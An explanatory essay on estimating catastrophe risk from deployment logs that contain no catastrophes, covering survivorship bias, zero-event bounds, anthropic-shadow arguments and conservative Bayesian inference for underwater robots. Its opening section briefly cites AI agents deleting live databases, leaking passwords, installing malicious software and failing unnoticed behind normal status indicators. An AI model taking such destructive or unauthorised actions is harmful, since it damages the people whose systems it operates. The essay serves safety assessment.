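# Learning from deployment logs of AI systems when catastrophic runs are never observed

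## What a log without catastrophes can and cannot show

AI systems leave logs of their use. A driverless car, for example, records what its sensors picked up and how its software responded, and a coding agent records the commands it issued and the files it changed. Developers use these logs to estimate how dangerous a system is, and often to train its next version. Disasters seldom appear in the logs, sometimes because the system is safe and sometimes because of how the logs were produced. Someone who has only the logs may be unable to tell which.

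A *run* is one episode of use, such as a robot's mission, a car's trip, or an agent's task from request to result. A *deployment log* is the stored record of runs in real use, and its contents vary widely. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), the record of an agent's run can be the full sequence of steps, the list of tool calls or just the finished product, as long as it holds enough for someone to recognise a failure. A *catastrophic run* ends in harm too serious to accept for the sake of learning from it. That threshold depends on the setting, so losing a hospital's patient records is catastrophic even though losing a test database is not. A *near miss* is a run that came close to catastrophe without reaching it, such as one in which an agent sent the command to delete a live database but lacked permission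 to carry it out. Near misses usually leave a record because logging continued to the end of the run.

### Why the catastrophe is missing

A log may contain no catastrophes for five different reasons. The simplest is that none has happened yet. If a failure occurs in one run in a million, a log of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of not containing it. Li and colleagues list leaked passwords for online services, deleted databases and the installation of malicious software among the failures that agent developers already know about and can patch or plan for. They are concerned with kinds of failure that nobody has seen, some of which may remain unseen however long developers monitor a system in use.

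A run can also destroy its own record. A drone that crashes at sea takes its memory card with it, and an agent that wipes a server may also wipe the log stored there. A milder problem arises when nobody notices the failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogues failures in a working AI agent system that continued for a while even though every status indicator showed normal operation. As the study notes, it includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so the longest-lasting ones may be missing. How well each failure could be reconstructed also depended on how long the operators had kept their logs.

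Some runs end safely after a person intervenes. When a safety driver brakes, for example, nobody learns for certain what would have happened otherwise. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) makes a similar point about automatic braking, where a safe outcome does not show that the braking was necessary.

In other cases, the raw records include the catastrophic run, but the software that prepares data for analysis or training removed it, perhaps because the run had crashed or was incomplete.

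The last reason a log may lack catastrophes is that it starts over when the system changes. Developers release a new version, or move the old one to a new city, and set the earlier data aside. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) says that assessors currently either reuse the old evidence in full or discard it. Discarding it removes the record of the old system's accidents, along with that of its years of safe operation.

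When a run's ending decides whether its record exists, the log is a sample selected by survival. The standard illustration is the work of Abraham Wald, a statistician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Around 1943 he wrote eight memoranda on how to judge the vulnerability of warplanes from the damage on those that came back, reprinted in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found little evidence for the popular story that the military wanted to armour the fuselage, where returning bombers had the most holes, and Wald told them to armour the engines instead. A later note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis does confirm the reasoning. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hit on the returning planes is in one of them. Either the enemy never hits the other area, or a hit there always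 brings the plane down, and Wald showed that damage on returning planes alone cannot separate the two explanations. He also needed to know how many planes had set out and how gunfire scatters over a plane, which can be found by firing dummy bullets. In one of his worked examples, 400 planes took part and 380 returned, 60 of them with hits. Assuming that enemy fire caused every loss and that earlier hits do not weaken a plane, he calculated that a single hit downs a plane about 15% of the time, whereas an estimate from the 60 damaged planes alone would be zero.

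The 400 is an example of a *launch count*, the number of runs started, recorded independently of how they ended. For an AI system, it could come from a dispatcher's list or from a counter on a separate server that goes up by one before the agent begins work. Most of what a clean log can show depends on having a launch count.

### When every launch is on the record

Let p be the chance that a single run ends in catastrophe. Assume for now that p is the same for every run and that one run's ending has no effect on another's. A single run returns safely with probability 1 − p, so n runs all return safely with probability

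(1 − p)ⁿ.

The *likelihood* of p, the unknown risk per run, is the probability of the observed data given an assumed value of p. For a log without catastrophes, the likelihood falls as p rises, so the log is evidence against higher values of p. If the risk were 1% per run, 1,000 runs would all be safe about four times in 100,000. At a risk of 0.1%, they would all be safe 37% of the time, and at 0.01%, about 90% of the time. A log of 1,000 safe runs therefore all but rules out a 1% risk but does little to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

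A common way to turn this into a single number is to ask how large p could be before a clean record became a 1-in-20 surprise. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the answer is

p ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for series of more than 30 patients. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million takes three million clean runs.

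As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the risk lies below the bound. Calculating a probability for the risk itself requires a *prior*, which expresses an opinion about the risk before seeing the data as a set of probabilities for the possible values of p. Multiplying the prior probability of each value by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the revised probabilities, called the *posterior*.

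When there are only two candidate rates, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety tests of AI models. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and a test of 520 prompts (the size of the public benchmark AdvBench) finds no harm. A clean test is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one, so a person who began with even odds should lower the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%. The same result would lower it to about 7% if the candidate rates were 1% and 0.5%, but only to 49% if they were one in 10,000 and one in 20,000.

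Clean results are therefore weaker evidence for rarer harms. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, clean results stop being useful for harm rates below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, where they cannot even halve the odds of the higher rate against one half as large. Kaur also disputes critics' view that such tests are nearly worthless, arguing that when a harm is common enough that a test should encounter it, its absence is strong evidence. At a rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed harm.

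When nothing has gone wrong, the choice of prior can matter as much as the data. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally probable initially. On that prior, the expected risk after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.1% after 1,000. Another standard "neutral" prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives about half that risk, 0.05%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) uses this disagreement to argue for building real knowledge into the prior, such as the record of similar systems. It also warns against using the 95% bound in later calculations for the sake of caution. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises a related objection to comparing one system's bound with another's observed rate. If a new robot has made 100 clean runs and an old one has failed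 in 10 of 1,000, comparing the new robot's bound of 3% with the old one's observed rate of 1% makes the new robot look three times as dangerous, even though it has never failed. Adding up bounds over many components similarly makes the total too pessimistic.

All of this depends on the two assumptions about p. A thousand runs under easy conditions are evidence about the risk only under those conditions. Runs whose outcomes share a cause are not separate pieces of evidence. If the 1,000 runs came in ten batches, each from a single day and a single software build, and each batch would have succeeded or failed as a whole, then n is 10 and the upper bound on the risk per batch is 26%. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge a similar problem in their model, which treats each decision by a car's safety monitor as independent, although successive decisions are plainly connected.

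A redesign violates the first assumption, because the old and new systems have different risks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues offer a way to keep part of the old evidence using conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the most pessimistic conclusion that the data and limited prior knowledge allow. Their example is a driverless car that has operated safely in a city in winter and must now operate there in summer. The failure probabilities in winter and summer are separate unknowns, and the likelihood is the product of two terms of the form (1 − x)ⁿ, one for each season. The assessor needs to supply only three beliefs rather than a full prior: 80% confidence, for each season, that the failure probability per traffic scenario is at most one in 10,000, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The method then searches all priors that fit those beliefs for the one least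 favorable to the car.

With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter data, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure probability is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, which is about the same increase that 120 summer scenarios would give. Most of the final confidence still comes from the 80% that the assessor assumed at the outset, and the gain levels off as the winter data grows. The car itself also stays the same in this example. The belief that new software is no worse than the old is harder to defend, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

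### When only survivors enter the file

Now suppose that nobody counted how many runs were launched, and that the log is a *survivors-only log*, which includes a run only if it did not end in catastrophe. This log may have exactly the same entries as the log of 1,000 safe runs above, but the likelihood is different.

Take any one entry. Given that it is in the file, what was the probability that it would record a safe return? A run returns safely with probability 1 − p, and a run gets into the file with probability 1 − p, since these are the same event. Dividing one by the other gives

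(1 − p) / (1 − p) = 1.

The same holds for every other entry, so the likelihood, which is the product of these probabilities, is 1 for every value of p below 1. (At p = 1 there would be no entries, so a log with any entries rules out p = 1 but nothing else.) The posterior therefore equals the prior, whether the log has ten entries or a million. There is a long-running dispute over whether humanity's own survival so far is uninformative in the same way.

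Very different histories can produce the same log. A log of 9,950 safe runs is equally consistent with 9,950 launches and no losses, 10,000 launches and 50 losses, or 19,900 launches of which half ended in disaster. Even a rough launch count limits the possibilities. If fuel receipts show that there were at most 10,100 launches, then at most 150 runs are missing, and the share lost is at most about 1.5%.

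A likelihood that assumes every launch is logged is wrong for a file that records only the runs that returned. Someone who sees 9,950 safe entries in such a file and computes 3/9,950 gets an upper bound of 0.03% on the catastrophe rate. That bound is not valid, because the formula needs the number of launches, and 9,950 is the number of returns.

### A worked example with two routes

A fleet of delivery robots can take either of two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes and never fails. Route B takes 8 minutes, but the operator loses the robot and its record in one run out of 200. The operator sends 10,000 runs along each route and loses 50 robots on B, which is the expected number. In this example, a lost robot and whatever it damaged cost as much as 10,000 minutes of operation.

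| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs launched | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs in the log | 10,000 | 9,950 |
| Losses in the log | 0 | 0 |
| Average time in the log | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Average cost with losses included | 10 minutes | about 58 minutes |

The 58 minutes are 8 minutes of travel plus 50 minutes, which is 1/200 of 10,000. A system that learns from the log has no access to that last row. It finds no failures on either route and prefers B because B is 20% faster. More data makes this worse by strengthening the preference. After a million launches on each route, the log would hold 995,000 clean runs on B.

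Statistical caution does not protect the learner either. Saving 2 minutes a run justifies a risk of at most one 10,000-minute loss in 5,000 runs. An analyst who mistakes log entries for launches and requires the 3/n bound to fall below that rate would hold off on approving B at 9,950 entries, where the bound is still a little too high. Past 15,000 entries, the bound drops below one in 5,000, and the analyst approves B too.

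*A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes the same problem in software that manages mobile phone networks. A program that trains only on configurations that worked will overestimate how robust they are and tend to choose brittle ones. The tutorial recommends complete logs of successes and failures, simulated failures, and statistical corrections that give surviving cases extra weight to make up for the missing ones. The corrections are of limited use on route B, because weighting 9,950 entries to represent 10,000 launches requires knowing that 99.5% of runs survive, and the file doesn't contain that number. Even with the right weights, the log would still contain only clean 8-minute trips.

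If we also record how many runs were launched, we can estimate the risk from the number that never return. If 10,000 runs are launched and 9,950 return, 50 are missing, so the estimated risk is 0.5%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4% to 0.7%. Even at the low end of that range, B loses about 45 minutes a run, so it is clearly the worse choice.

A record may be missing because a radio cut out or a disk filled up, not because the robot was lost. Wald had the same problem, since some planes presumably went down through mechanical failure, and he assumed that enemy fire had brought them all down. The operator here can make a much weaker assumption, because B is better only if fewer than two of the 50 missing runs were real losses. Searching for a handful of the robots would probably be enough to find out.

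The operator has to count launches and returns separately for each route. A single count for the whole fleet would show 20,000 launches and 19,950 returns, so the operator would know that 50 robots were lost, but not on which route.

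## Human survival as evidence about extinction risk

An operator can notice that a delivery robot has disappeared, but nobody would be left to notice that humanity had gone extinct. Anyone who studies the Earth's past will therefore find that humanity's ancestors survived it, however dangerous it was. Philosophers and scientists have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether this makes the past a misleading guide to extinction risk.

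### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the problem in *Anthropic Shadow*. The shadow consists of the histories that no observers could find in their own past, because those histories would have left no observers. People estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions from how often such events have happened. Ćirković and his colleagues argue that these estimates are systematically too low for events that leave no observers.

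Ćirković had already set out the arithmetic in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In his toy model, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption happens during some stretch of time with probability P, and humans survive it with probability Q. Humans are around afterwards in two cases. Either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and they survived it, which has probability PQ. The probability that survivors find an eruption in their past is therefore

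PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Ćirković sets P, the probability of an eruption per million years, at 0.5 and Q, the probability that people survive one, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times as high. The gap widens as Q falls, and when Q is zero, no inhabited planet has an eruption in its past, however likely eruptions are. Ćirković concludes that past occurrences are no basis for predicting disasters that nobody can survive.

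Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for a bound on cosmic catastrophes that avoided this effect. They point out that even if something sterilized the average region of space every 10,000 years, we would still find ourselves in a region that had survived. They therefore used evidence from other planets and stars. The planets from Mercury to Neptune still exert their normal gravity, so nothing has turned them into black holes or exotic matter in 4.6 billion years. Stars more than 10 billion years old are also common.

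This evidence doesn't cover vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a state of lower energy and the destruction spreads at the speed of light, so nobody can see it happen elsewhere before it reaches them. For this scenario, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation. If such events strike any region at random, once every τ years on average, a region survives t years with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, few late-forming planets last long enough to produce observers, so most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed by this survival probability. Nobody knows how long observers take to evolve, but that time contributes the same factor for every formation date, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

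The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the average time before a cosmic disaster destroyed a planet were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed so late, and if it were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the rate at no more than about one disaster per billion years. They used this bound to address fears that particle accelerators could set off a similar disaster. A report on the Brookhaven collider had concluded that such disasters would occur naturally at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would cause them, so the annual risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion. The bound does not cover dangers that arise only with new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

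### Counting survival as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. Thomas accepts the 9% as what survivors should expect to find if they already know P. But real survivors know what is in the record and want to estimate P. They also know that they survived, which is more probable when P is low.

The table compares two values of P for a planet whose people find no eruption in their past, with Q still at 0.1.

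| | P = 0.5 | P = 0.1 | Ratio in favor of P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that people survive | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
| Probability of a clean record, given survival | 0.909 | 0.989 | 1.09 |
| Probability of both | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Someone who takes survival for granted uses only the middle row and learns almost nothing about P. Multiplying by the top row restores the rest of the evidence, and this works for any values of P and Q:

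(1 − P + PQ) × (1 − P) / (1 − P + PQ) = 1 − P.

The result is the chance of no eruption, which is the same likelihood a person would use if they ignored selection. The bias appears only if someone conditions on survival without also counting survival as evidence. After ten clean periods, the full evidence favors the lower risk by about 360 to 1, while the middle row alone favors it by 2.3 to 1. If Q were zero, the middle row would be 1 in both columns and survival would supply all the evidence, but the bottom row would be the same.

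The cancellation still works when the record contains eruptions, though this is less obvious. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, the 9% frequency that Ćirković's survivors would expect at P = 0.5. Given survival, this record is about 3.9 times as probable at P = 0.5 as at P = 1/11. But the chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14% at P = 0.5 and 39% at P = 1/11, which favors 1/11 by a factor of about 280. Overall, the evidence favors 1/11 by about 72 to 1. Treating the eruption as one head in 11 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P gives exactly the same odds.

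Thomas explains this with the example of a man who tosses a coin repeatedly to learn how often it lands heads. Each time it does, there is a known chance that his dog will bark, but the dog never barks. Once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further information about the coin, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads. Heads correspond to eruptions in the volcano model, and a bark corresponds to extinction.

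The man would have survived hearing a bark, but people on Earth would not have survived an extinction. To address that difference, Thomas imagines Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out everyone on Earth, whereas Jack, who lives there, could not. Yet the two can know all the same facts about eruptions and about each other's existence, and then the only thing left for Jack to learn is that he is Jack and not Jill. Thomas sees no reason why learning this should change Jack's estimate of P. On this view, the evidence people have is what matters, even if they could not have had different evidence.

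Applied to Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, the argument takes the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay at face value, which rules out values of τ below 4.5 billion years at the 95% level. Their own method rules out only values below 2.5 billion years at that level. Thomas finds the same omission in a 2019 estimate of humanity's natural extinction rate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, and surviving that long is a million times as probable if the annual extinction risk is one in 100 million as if it is 7 in 100,000. The three researchers worried that a species might need a long time to become able to study its past, in which case any species that did so would find a long record of survival. If it needed the full 200,000 years, their correction would remove the millionfold difference. Thomas restores the difference by counting humanity's survival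 itself as evidence.

### Rival rules for one's own existence

Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the usual way, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Philosophers dispute this and have proposed several rules for such cases. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people reason as if they were picked at random from everyone in their world, or from some narrower group. The *self-indication assumption* also gives more weight to possible worlds with more people.

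Forum writers who reject the anthropic shadow have compared self-sampling and self-indication, often using the Cold War as their example. Suppose the Cold War was either dangerous, with a 90% chance of causing extinction, or fairly safe, with a 10% chance, and that the two were equally probable beforehand. Suppose also that if humanity survives, as many people live after the war as before it. Under self-sampling, the probability of finding oneself after the war is half the chance of survival. That is half of 10%, or 5%, if the war was dangerous, and half of 90%, or 45%, if it was fairly safe, so the odds are 9 to 1 that it was fairly safe. Self-indication doubles the weight of the worlds where humanity survives, because they have twice as many people, but it does so for both versions of the war, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. Under either rule, the probability that the war was dangerous falls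 from 50% to 10%.

In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong reports asking seven people at or around an effective altruism conference whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Five got it wrong. Armstrong thinks they confused the probability that humanity survived, given that people are here discussing the war, with the probability that the war was safe, given that humanity survived. The first is 1 whether or not the war was dangerous, but that does not settle the second. Armstrong later marked the rest of the post, which proposed a broader theory, as obsolete. The disagreement in the comments is about whether a person living after the war has already taken survival into account and so has nothing left to update on.

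Russian roulette shows the problem with never treating survival as evidence. A player has two six-chamber revolvers, one holding a single bullet and the other five. The player picks one at random, fires, survives, and has to fire again with either gun, spinning the cylinder before each shot. If survival were no evidence about which gun it was, the player would have no reason to keep it. But before the game starts, the player can calculate that keeping the same gun gives a 36% chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives 14%.

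Survival can still be only weak evidence that a risk is low. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight lowers the estimated annual risk of nuclear war only modestly after 62 years without one. Dynomight also notes that someone who takes up "free solo chainsaw juggling" and is unhurt after a few months of weekends has not shown that it is safe, because a few months of luck do not outweigh the strong prior reasons to think it dangerous.

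### What defenders of the shadow can answer

One could insist that our existence cannot count as evidence because reasoning starts from it. The same question comes up about the origin of life, where *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (Baxter, 2026) makes its argument conditional on treating the existence of life as evidence. Anyone who denies that existence is evidence has to explain why a Russian roulette player who has survived should keep the same gun.

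The anthropic shadow is easier to defend if there are other worlds. Suppose a great many inhabited planets each have their own Cold War, and the wars are either all dangerous or all fairly safe. Either way, some people will be alive after a war. If a person reasons as though picked at random from only those people, they are certain to find themselves alive after a war in both cases, so their survival is no evidence of safety and the odds stay even. If the group also includes everyone who lived before the wars, the probability of finding oneself after one is 9% in the dangerous case and 47% in the safer one, so the odds are about 5 to 1 in favor of safety. Under self-indication, the odds are still 9 to 1. *Nuclear Fine Tuning* argues similarly that the existence of other universes would undercut the inference from our survival to relative nuclear stability.

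The full shadow thus depends on both the other worlds and a narrow choice of group, and that choice is hard to defend. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, multiply the probability that a particular person exists by the probability of picking that person from a wider population. They argue that the choice of population makes no real difference as long as it is large enough for the question. A group of only the people alive after the war looks too small for a question about how many survive. In their example, someone who survives a worldwide calamity should take this as some evidence that a large share of humanity did too.

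But their analysis also gives defenders some support. If there are a million places where observers could arise, our existence is strong evidence against a chance far below one in a million per place, but it hardly helps us distinguish one in 1,000 from one in two. If that chance includes the chance of escaping early catastrophes, our existence alone is also weak evidence about how common those catastrophes are.

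*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin 2022, with two anonymous coauthors) offers a different defense. If sterilizing catastrophes had a half-life of 100 million years, meaning that half of all planets suffer one in that time, the probability of the Earth lasting 45 half-lives, as it has, would be about one in 35 trillion. Turchin does not find such luck absurd, since the chemical origin of life may have required even more. He grants that observers are more likely to live where catastrophes are rarer. With a half-life of 200 million years, about six million times as many planets would survive this long (the paper gives 500 million, apparently by mistake). He answers that every Earth-like planet may face some minimum level of danger, leaving no safer ones for us to live on. That may be true, but then the pessimism comes from a prior belief about planets, not from the geological record.

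Turchin worries that a long-overdue catastrophe might need only a small trigger. His main example is a climate tipping point beyond which the Earth would heat up to about 65°C, and he notes that carbon dioxide is now rising unusually fast. His concern is reasonable even if there is no anthropic shadow, because a safe record under old conditions is limited evidence about new ones.

For cosmic catastrophes, at least, it makes little practical difference which side is right, because Tegmark and Bostrom's figure of 2.5 billion years and Thomas's figure of 4.5 billion differ by less than a factor of two.

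### Developers who outlive the failed run

Whether survival counts as evidence depends on how the survivor came to be in the sample. Thomas describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found ten centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and watched all of them reach 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. The dispute over human extinction is hard to settle because people disagree about which case humanity resembles.

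A developer of AI systems rarely has this problem, because it usually outlives a failed run and, like Jill on Mars, could have found out about it. A developer that counts its launches has also, in effect, chosen its sample at the start. If it kept no count, it lost the evidence through poor record-keeping, which it can fix for future runs and sometimes for past ones.

A system that learns only from a filtered file is in a worse position. Thomas also describes a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish. If she knows about the holes, she will not conclude that the pond has no small fish. A learner with no information about how its file was filtered is likely to make the corresponding mistake and conclude that catastrophic runs do not happen.

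## Underwater robots that estimate their own risk of catastrophic failure

A robot that turns valves or inspects pipelines on the seabed often works out of contact with its operators. Puncturing a pipeline may be catastrophic, and the robot itself is expensive to lose. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) introduces software that lets such a robot estimate its own risk. The software models how the robot moves between safe and dangerous situations. It updates the model's probabilities as mission data come in and uses them to compute the chance that a mission will end in catastrophe. If that chance rises too high, the robot can abort the mission or restart with a different plan. The software runs separately from the robot's main planner, as an extra layer of protection.

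Zhao and colleagues argue that the data for this model will in effect never include a catastrophic failure, for two reasons. Careful design may reduce the chance of catastrophe in a dangerous situation to between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, so nobody can run enough missions to see many. When a catastrophe does happen, engineers normally redesign the robot, which makes the failure data obsolete.

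Failures of old designs can still help estimate the risk of a new one. Suppose a company loses five versions of a robot in turn, redesigning it and starting a new log after each loss. The sixth version's log contains no catastrophe, but the five losses show how often the company has wrongly thought a design was safe. The prior for the sixth version's risk should account for those losses, but an analyst who sees only the current log will leave them out.

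### Unsafe states and the final step

The model is a Markov chain, a set of states where the probability of moving from one to another depends only on the current state. Zhao and colleagues arrange the states in three layers. The top layer holds normal operation, such as searching for a panel of valves. The middle layer holds unsafe states, such as muddy water with poor visibility. The bottom layer holds failures, including catastrophic ones. From an unsafe state, the robot can either recover or fail.

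In this model, a robot must enter an unsafe state before a catastrophe can happen. Robots enter unsafe states often enough for a log to show how common they are, but nobody has observed an unsafe state lead to a catastrophe.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose a log records 40 unsafe states per million runs, and that each has a chance of somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 of ending in catastrophe. The risk per run is then between

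40/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 4 in 100 million

and

40/1,000,000 × 1/20 = 2 in a million.

These estimates differ by a factor of 50, entirely because they assume different chances that an unsafe state leads to catastrophe. If the log covers exactly a million runs, the rate of unsafe states is also uncertain, but only within a range of about 29 to 54 per million. All 40 runs that reached an unsafe state ended safely, but that is weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe. It would happen 96% of the time if the chance were 1 in 1,000, and 13% of the time if it were 1 in 20, which is too often to rule out the higher figure.

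Splitting the risk this way does not get more information out of the same log. Applying the 3/n rule for clean records to the 40 unsafe states gives an upper bound of 3/40 for the final step. Multiplying by 40 per million gives three per million, the same bound the rule gives for a million clean runs without the split. The split helps because engineers can study the final step separately. They could put a robot into muddy water in a test tank 1,000 times, whereas waiting for 1,000 unsafe states to arise in use would take 25 million runs. The tests are useful only if the tank is enough like the sea. The split also lets the robot raise its estimate of the risk when it gets into unsafe states more often than usual, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

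### Estimating a step that has never happened

Let x be the chance that one time step in an unsafe state leads to catastrophe, and suppose the log shows n such steps, all without one. The likelihood is (1 − x)ⁿ, as it was for clean runs. If f(x) is the prior, the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible values of x weighted by their posterior probabilities, is

E(x | data) = ∫ x(1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx / ∫ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx,

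with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Because the log contains no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

Suppose two engineers are both 90% sure that the final step is impossible, so x is zero. Engineer A thinks that x is 1 in 20 if the step is possible, while Engineer B thinks it is 1 in 1,000. The table gives each engineer's posterior mean, in catastrophes per 100,000 steps.

| Clean steps in the unsafe state | Engineer A | Engineer B |
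|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 3.9 |

Engineer A starts 50 times as pessimistic as B but is more optimistic than B after 100 clean steps. If the risk were 1 in 20, a catastrophe would almost certainly have happened by then, so A becomes nearly certain that there is no risk at all. B has learned little, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 would usually not cause a catastrophe within 100 steps. A prior that looks cautious at the start can therefore lead to an incautious estimate after some clean data.

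### Finding the most pessimistic prior

Neither engineer could easily defend an exact figure of 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method applied earlier to a car's winter and summer driving, needs only a limited belief that the evidence can support. For example, Zhao and colleagues suggest being 80% confident that a catastrophe cannot happen in this unsafe state, or 90% confident that its probability is below 1 in 1,000. An assessor might base such a belief on proof that the developers followed a strict level of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics.

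Here the least favorable prior is the one that gives the highest posterior mean. Suppose the assessor believes that x is zero with probability θ. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, of City, University of London, proved in 2013 that the least favorable prior then puts probability θ on zero and the remaining 1 − θ on a single value q. Both engineers' priors have this form, with different values of q.

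The remaining task is to find the worst q. A very small q adds little to the estimated risk. A large q would be dangerous if true, but the clean record has made it very improbable. The contribution of q to the estimate is proportional to q(1 − q)ⁿ, which is greatest when q = 1/(n + 1). After 100 clean steps, that is 1 in 101, a risk at which a record of 100 clean steps would still come about 37% of the time. Putting this q into the formula, and dropping a small term from the denominator to keep the result simple, gives

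E(x | data) ≤ (1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ.

The last factor is close to 0.37 when n is large. With θ at 90% and 100 clean steps, the bound is about 41 catastrophes per 100,000 steps, several times either engineer's estimate.

Doubling the number of clean steps roughly halves the bound. Raising θ from 90% to 99% divides it by 11, as much as 11 times as many clean steps would. The bound is the worst case only among priors that give x a 90% chance of being exactly zero. Laplace's uniform prior gives zero no special weight, and after the same 100 clean steps it gives a risk of 980 per 100,000, which is 24 times the bound.

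### The valve-turning mission

Zhao and colleagues tried the framework on a robot that searches for a valve panel and then turns the valves. The missions were simulated, although the paper's abstract mentions data from a real deployment. The probabilities were based on information from PANDORA, a European project on underwater robots. Simulation let them compare the estimates with the true values. They set the chance of catastrophe in muddy water at one in 100,000 per step and simulated 49 past missions, none of which ended in catastrophe. The software then assessed a 50th mission.

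For the frequent moves, the software combined the log with rough guesses from experts. At one of its two search speeds, for example, the robot took 1,566 steps, of which 301 led into muddy water. The experts' guess for this probability was anything from 10% to 50%, and it counted for as much as 100 to 300 observed steps. At the upper end, the estimate is

(300 × 0.5 + 301) / (300 + 1,566) = 24%,

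and the same sum with 10% in place of 50% gives 18%. The true value was 20%.

The assessor's only input to the final step was 90% confidence that catastrophe was impossible. The software estimated the risk at 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the true value. The bound reaches that figure after roughly 1,250 steps in muddy water without a catastrophe. An assessor who started with 50% confidence would have obtained a bound nine times as high from the same log.

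The software then combined everything into a forecast for the next mission, with a 0.08% to 0.16% chance of catastrophe and an 86% to 96% chance of success. The range for catastrophe comes entirely from the seven other probabilities in the model. It leaves out any uncertainty about the final step, because that estimate was entered as a single number.

In this simulation, the assessor's main belief, that catastrophe was impossible, was false. The estimate was still on the safe side after 49 missions, but with a little over three times as much data it would most probably have been too low. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of clean steps, and with θ at 90% it falls below the true risk of one in 100,000 after about 4,100 of them. A robot with that risk has a 96% chance of completing 4,100 steps without a catastrophe. The estimate is conservative for an assessor whose 90% confidence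 is well founded, but an assessor cannot tell from a clean log that this confidence is misplaced.

The count of unsafe steps must also be correct. Zhao and colleagues describe a robot whose sensor fails to detect muddy water, so the software registers normal conditions and keeps the robot at its usual search speed. The robot would keep searching without finding the panel or recording any mud. The software could raise an alarm, because several of its estimates would drift out of their expected ranges at the same time. Without the alarm, its estimate for the final step would be of little use, because the robot normally slows down in mud and the clean steps in the log are evidence only about slow movement.

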